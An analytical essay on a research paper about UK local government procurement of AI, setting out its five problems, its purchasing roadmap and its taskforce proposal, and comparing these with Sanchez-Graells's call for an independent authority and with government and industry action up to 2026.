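The researchers interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations. Some had bought technology for councils or sold it to them, and others worked in central government, regulation, universities or charities. The researchers then held a workshop for 17 people under the Chatham House rule, which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. They later tested their draft recommendations with a group of central and local government officials.

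Machirori and Studman call this "a small piece of research". It does not examine any one service, such as housing or social care, and they warn that the findings are not prescriptive. The paper also has no case study of a purchase and rarely gives the number of people who made a point. Of the 19 participants named in the acknowledgements, only four are listed with a council (Barnsley, Camden or Manchester). The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that much of the evidence about council buyers came from people who work with them.

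### Five problems

Machirori and Studman sort the participants' complaints into five groups:

- Confusing rules: buyers have to interpret a lot of separate guidance, and procurement law gives them little help with AI in particular.
- Poor data and infrastructure: council records may be incomplete, and old computer systems may not work with new software.
- Uncertainty about AI: buyers often cannot find out how a product works or how it has performed elsewhere.
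- Unequal expertise: suppliers know much more about AI than the people buying it.
- A concentrated market: a few large suppliers have most of the bargaining power.

The problems make each other worse. A buyer who cannot judge a product has to trust the supplier, and a supplier with few competitors has little reason to provide better information.

### A purchase from start to finish

The paper includes a five-stage roadmap for buying AI: defining the problem, finding a route to the market, choosing a type of tool, agreeing the purchase and checking the results. A council might use it, for example, to buy a tool that reduces the time its housing officers spend writing up interviews with tenants.

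The council first has to work out whether it needs AI. Ideally, commissioners, IT staff and people who know the housing service would agree on the problem and on what success would look like. But interviewees said some councils bought AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and keep up with others. Data and digital specialists complained that colleagues sometimes consulted them only after making the decision. A council that worked this way might discover too late that its new transcription tool did not work with its old case records system, and have to pay for an upgrade.

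Buyers face confusing rules from the start. The official guidance at the time had no agreed definition of AI, so a housing manager without technical training would have to work out alone which type of product suited the job.

Next, the council can look for a supplier by running its own competition or using a framework, which is a list of approved suppliers. Participants said central government frameworks tended to have a high minimum contract value, which kept smaller companies out. Both buyers and suppliers found it unclear whether anyone had vetted the listed companies or their products. A listed company may be selling another developer's technology, so it can be hard to trace who is responsible for a fault. Some suppliers avoid the official routes and sell directly to councils.

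Machirori and Studman give no figures for market share, so it is difficult to say how concentrated the market is. In *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government*, an article from spring 2025, Machirori wrote that small and medium-sized companies were more likely than larger ones to supply councils, but complained that the larger ones still set the pace.

The council then has to choose between a ready-made product and one designed for it. It would want to know how often each tool makes mistakes, and perhaps whether it copes with different accents. Suppliers may refuse to explain how their models work, saying this is their intellectual property. Other councils could help, but they share little about what they have tried. Participants said some suppliers took advantage of this by exaggerating how widely and successfully others used their products.

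Before signing, the council can run a pilot and assess the effects on equality and data protection. The contract should also settle who owns the recordings and summaries. Councils that had given suppliers data to develop a system did not always know whether the supplier would profit from the data, whether they would get it back, or whether they would have to pay for new insights. A council that does not think of these questions can be stuck with a contract for a product that does not do what it wanted.

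Once the tool is in use, the council should check whether it saves time and whether it has harmed any tenants. Many councils lack the staff to record whom a system affects, and they may leave the evaluation to suppliers, who "mark their own homework". If the summaries prove unreliable, the council may not know how to get compensation. Workshop participants wanted the data protection and equality regulators to explain how they would support a council in that position.

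Later evidence supports parts of this account. Sanchez-Graells writes in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons before jumping in* that the National Audit Office found central government departments also awarded digital contracts without enough preparation and did not make full use of their own experts. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *Fix the plumbing before chasing AI hype, public sector leaders warn* that old technology, fragmented decisions and limited capacity were still holding back organisations outside central government, such as councils.

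### The proposed taskforce

Machirori and Studman first drafted separate recommendations for particular departments and agencies, but changed their minds after discussing them with officials. Many groups in central and local government were already working on parts of the problem, but they were short of resources, struggled to share information and sometimes duplicated each other's work. Separate recommendations would have done little to change that, so the paper makes one main recommendation, a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government.

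Central and local government would own the taskforce jointly, and it would run for at least three years. Its members would come from several departments, including the Treasury and the local government ministry, MHCLG, as well as from the two regulators and the Local Government Association. Council buyers could join on secondment. It would begin with four actions:

- make laws and guidance clear, consistent and practical
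- collect evidence on which AI systems councils use and how well they work, and set measures of success
- create governance structures, contract templates and assessment frameworks that give councils a stronger bargaining position
- recommend skills and training that would help buyers question suppliers' claims.

The evidence would probably be the most immediately useful part, because the imaginary council could look up how a transcription tool had performed elsewhere before paying for it. Machirori and Studman also wanted residents to be able to report their experiences of AI in local services. For the contract templates, they suggested learning from the United States, where the city of San José hosts a coalition of public bodies working on AI.

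The proposal is weaker on funding and powers. The paper gives no budget, and the taskforce could only try to influence the government on compensation for failed systems. Machirori and Studman recognised that the taskforce might become one more group in a crowded field, and wanted it to bring existing networks together. They also accepted that building councils' skills would take longer than the taskforce would last, so they suggested an independent panel to advise councils with little knowledge of AI.

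### The case for an independent authority

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks public buyers should not be the main protection against harmful AI. He argued this in a University of Bristol policy briefing, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, which responded to the government's 2023 white paper, not to the taskforce proposal.

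He argues, in part, that buyers lack digital skills, as Machirori and Studman also found. He adds that buyers have a conflict of interest. A public body that hopes to save money with AI also has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use, and it may put its own plans ahead of the rights of the people affected.

Sanchez-Graells (2024) argues in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* that a law requiring, for example, 90% accuracy from every system would make little sense, because errors do more damage in some services than in others, and a more accurate system may be harder to explain. Each buyer therefore has to negotiate with the supplier what accuracy to require, how to measure it and how many errors in a row to tolerate. The supplier usually knows more and can steer the negotiation. Afterwards, enforcing the contract falls mostly to the team using the system,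 which may accept lower accuracy to meet its own targets.

Better training and contract templates would help with negotiation, but the conflict of interest would remain. Sanchez-Graells therefore proposes an independent "AI in the Public Sector Authority". It would check industry standards before buyers relied on them, and public bodies would need its permission before using an AI system. In the academic version of the argument, *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he calls the government's reliance on buyers a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong answer given with great confidence.

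Both sides think that the guidance is inadequate, that public bodies need more expertise and that suppliers have too much influence over the terms. Sanchez-Graells cites the institute's research on the guidance. Machirori and Studman want enforceable checks on AI products and more powers and resources for regulators.

Machirori and Studman disagree with Sanchez-Graells mainly about how much a buyer could do with better support. They want to equip councils to use AI well, whereas he wants public bodies to adopt it more slowly, with temporary safeguards while those bodies improve their skills and data. He admits that this message is unpopular and that critics may accuse him of delaying improvements to struggling services. Licensing would be a heavy requirement for low-risk software, but his concern about conflicts of interest is hard to address without some outside check.

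### Government action since 2024

The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, about three months after the institute released the paper. Machirori and Studman had hoped the taskforce would start at the same time and evaluate how well the Act worked for AI.

The minister Jones (2025) wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the Act should make it easier for small and innovative companies to compete. Under its new "competitive flexible procedure", a public body can take a project from research through a prototype to full use. This could help councils test a system before committing to it. Jones thought it was too early to assess the Act's effects fully. The Act has no rules specifically for AI.

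In her 2025 article, Machirori argued that the need for a taskforce had "only grown stronger". She still wanted evidence, training and contract templates, but gave more prominence to research on dominant suppliers and independent advice for councils with fewer resources. Her new list omitted clearer laws and guidance, the first action in the original proposal.

The closest government equivalent is Local AI, a team described in MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026). The team helps councils navigate the AI market and builds tools for many of them to share. One tool, Local Transcribe, records and summarises conversations between council staff and residents, initially in housing. A council that adopted it might not need to buy a tool like the one in the example above.

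Local AI has taken on several of the jobs intended for the taskforce. MHCLG's *Use AI to improve local services* lists help with choosing suppliers, checks on AI systems and evidence sharing between councils. Smith (2026), the ministry's AI director, also named a competitive market as one of the programme's aims in *Collaboration as critical infrastructure*. However, Local AI is a ministry programme, not a body owned jointly by central government and councils. Its published plans mention neither contract templates nor a national record of the AI that councils have bought.

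*The AI Procurement Tracker*, from the private company Tussell, counts 2,224 AI contracts across the UK public sector between January 2018 and 12 October 2026, worth £5.2 billion in total. A council would also need to know which of those systems worked.

Two other new bodies resemble the taskforce in some respects. The Government Digital Service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel has a similar mix of members, from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society. Its chair, Tennison (2026), reported in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that the panel first met in March. It covers responsible AI in general, a much wider subject than what councils buy.

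The other is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which the government announced in July 2026 in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. Its job is to carry out the government's AI strategy and encourage the use of AI across the public sector. The announcement does not mention council procurement. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government had given few details of the taskforce's remit.

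The same reorganisation ended the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a separate department. The Crown Commercial Service had already become the Government Commercial Agency in April, according to the agency's *Buyer's guidance*. Machirori and Studman had proposed both the department and the Crown Commercial Service as members of their taskforce, so anyone reviving the idea would have to revise the membership.

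In September, the government launched £100 million of procurement competitions for British AI start-ups. Benn (2026), in *Government launches £100m AI scheme to back innovation and transform public services*, says they aim to improve NHS productivity, defence and cyber security and help the economy grow. The competitions could help smaller companies compete with the large suppliers. They are also an example of what Sanchez-Graells warned against, because a buyer expected to support an industry has another reason to overlook a product's faults.

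### Councils and suppliers

The clearest sign of the paper's influence is the Local Government Association's guide *Responsibly buying AI*, which cites *Spending wisely*, alongside the association's own research and survey, as evidence that council staff need the help the guide offers. It is impossible to tell how different the guide would have been without the paper. The guide's questions should help buyers know what to ask, although a powerful supplier could still refuse to answer.

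Before the 2024 election, the Local Government Association proposed its own new body, a Local Government Centre for Digital Technology, which would support investment, skills and pilot projects and help to shape the market. The association also wants ways for councils to buy AI collectively. Collective buying responds more directly to the power of large suppliers than better guidance does, because a group of councils is a more valuable customer than any one of them.

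Suppliers acknowledge many of the same problems. The trade association techUK surveyed more than 40 buyers and suppliers of local government technology for its *Public Sector Procurement Landscape 2025* (2025). It found that the two groups persistently disagreed about transparency and how they dealt with each other.

Participants at a half-day workshop in March 2026, including suppliers, buyers, lawyers and risk managers, made more specific complaints about AI. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reported that suppliers mostly disclosed too little about their products and that buyers lacked the knowledge or bargaining power to demand more. Buyers rarely asked for model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits, largely because most could not interpret them. Liability for system failures was "almost entirely unresolved".

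The criticism of suppliers is more convincing because it comes from a body that represents technology companies. But the workshop covered both private and public buyers, so it cannot show how common these problems are in councils.

techUK also reported momentum towards a minimum set of checks that any organisation could use, and towards certifying individual AI products, which is different from accrediting the companies that sell them. Certification could spare a small council from having to assess a model itself, provided that someone other than the supplier did the testing.
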